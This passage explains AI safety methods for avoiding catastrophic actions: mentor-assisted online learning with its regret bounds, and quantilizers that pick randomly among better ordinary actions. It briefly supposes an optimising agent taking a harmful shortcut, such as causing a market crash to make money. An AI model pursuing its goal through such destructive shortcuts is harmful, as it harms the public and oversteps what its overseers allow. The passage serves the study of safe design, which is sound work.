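Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour to limit excessive caution. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, base their whole method on a mentor and avoid using the posterior because it is hard to compute.

At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because a single catastrophe counts as total failure. A learner that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The learner's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

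Plaut and colleagues assume throughout that advice carries over between similar situations. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's choice there, then

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

If $L$ is 0.1 and the situations are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's earlier action adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

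Even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, a learner that asks the mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The right action may change so often between nearby situations that the learner mostly has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risks add up over many steps. The researchers therefore also require the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn.

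The learner gives more weight to candidate policies that have matched the mentor's answers, and picks one to propose an action. It then finds the situation most similar to the current one in which the mentor took that action. If the two situations are too different, it asks the mentor what to do. It also occasionally asks at random. Over a long enough period, both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

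That can take an extremely long time. With $n$ numbers describing each situation and $T$ steps, the upper limit on regret shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the upper limit on the share of steps where the learner asks the mentor shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the limit on regret takes 8 times as many steps when $n$ is 1, and about 2 million times as many when $n$ is 10. After a million steps, the limit on questions is 10% of steps when $n$ is 1, but still 72% when $n$ is 10. A real learner may do better than these limits. The theory also assumes that the mentor answers immediately, which the robotaxis' remote workers could not do during the blackout.

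*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where an action can permanently change what the agent can do later. The agent must also earn a high reward, and the guarantee is weaker. Average regret per step approaches zero, but total regret may keep growing.

### Choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

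A quantilizer limits harm without hypotheses about the world or a mentor to ask. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people usually take, and ranks them by how well they serve the goal. It then picks at random from the best fraction $q$. An agent that always takes the highest-ranked action may find a bizarre shortcut, such as making money on the stock market by causing a crash, but a quantilizer is unlikely to take a shortcut that people would rarely take.

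With $q = 0.1$, no action can become more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. If $c$ is the cost of an action and is never negative, then

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer that picks at random from the best tenth of actions has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. For the best hundredth, the limit is 1 in 100. According to MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, no rule for choosing actions does better with the same limit on expected harm. But the quantilizer usually passes over the best action, even when that action is safe.

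Repeated choices weaken the protection. Over three decisions, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions, assuming independent costs, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from and how to choose $q$. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A change in conditions can also make ordinary actions unsafe. If a flood raises the share of ordinary actions that are disastrous from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the same quantilizer's limit on the chance of disaster rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.
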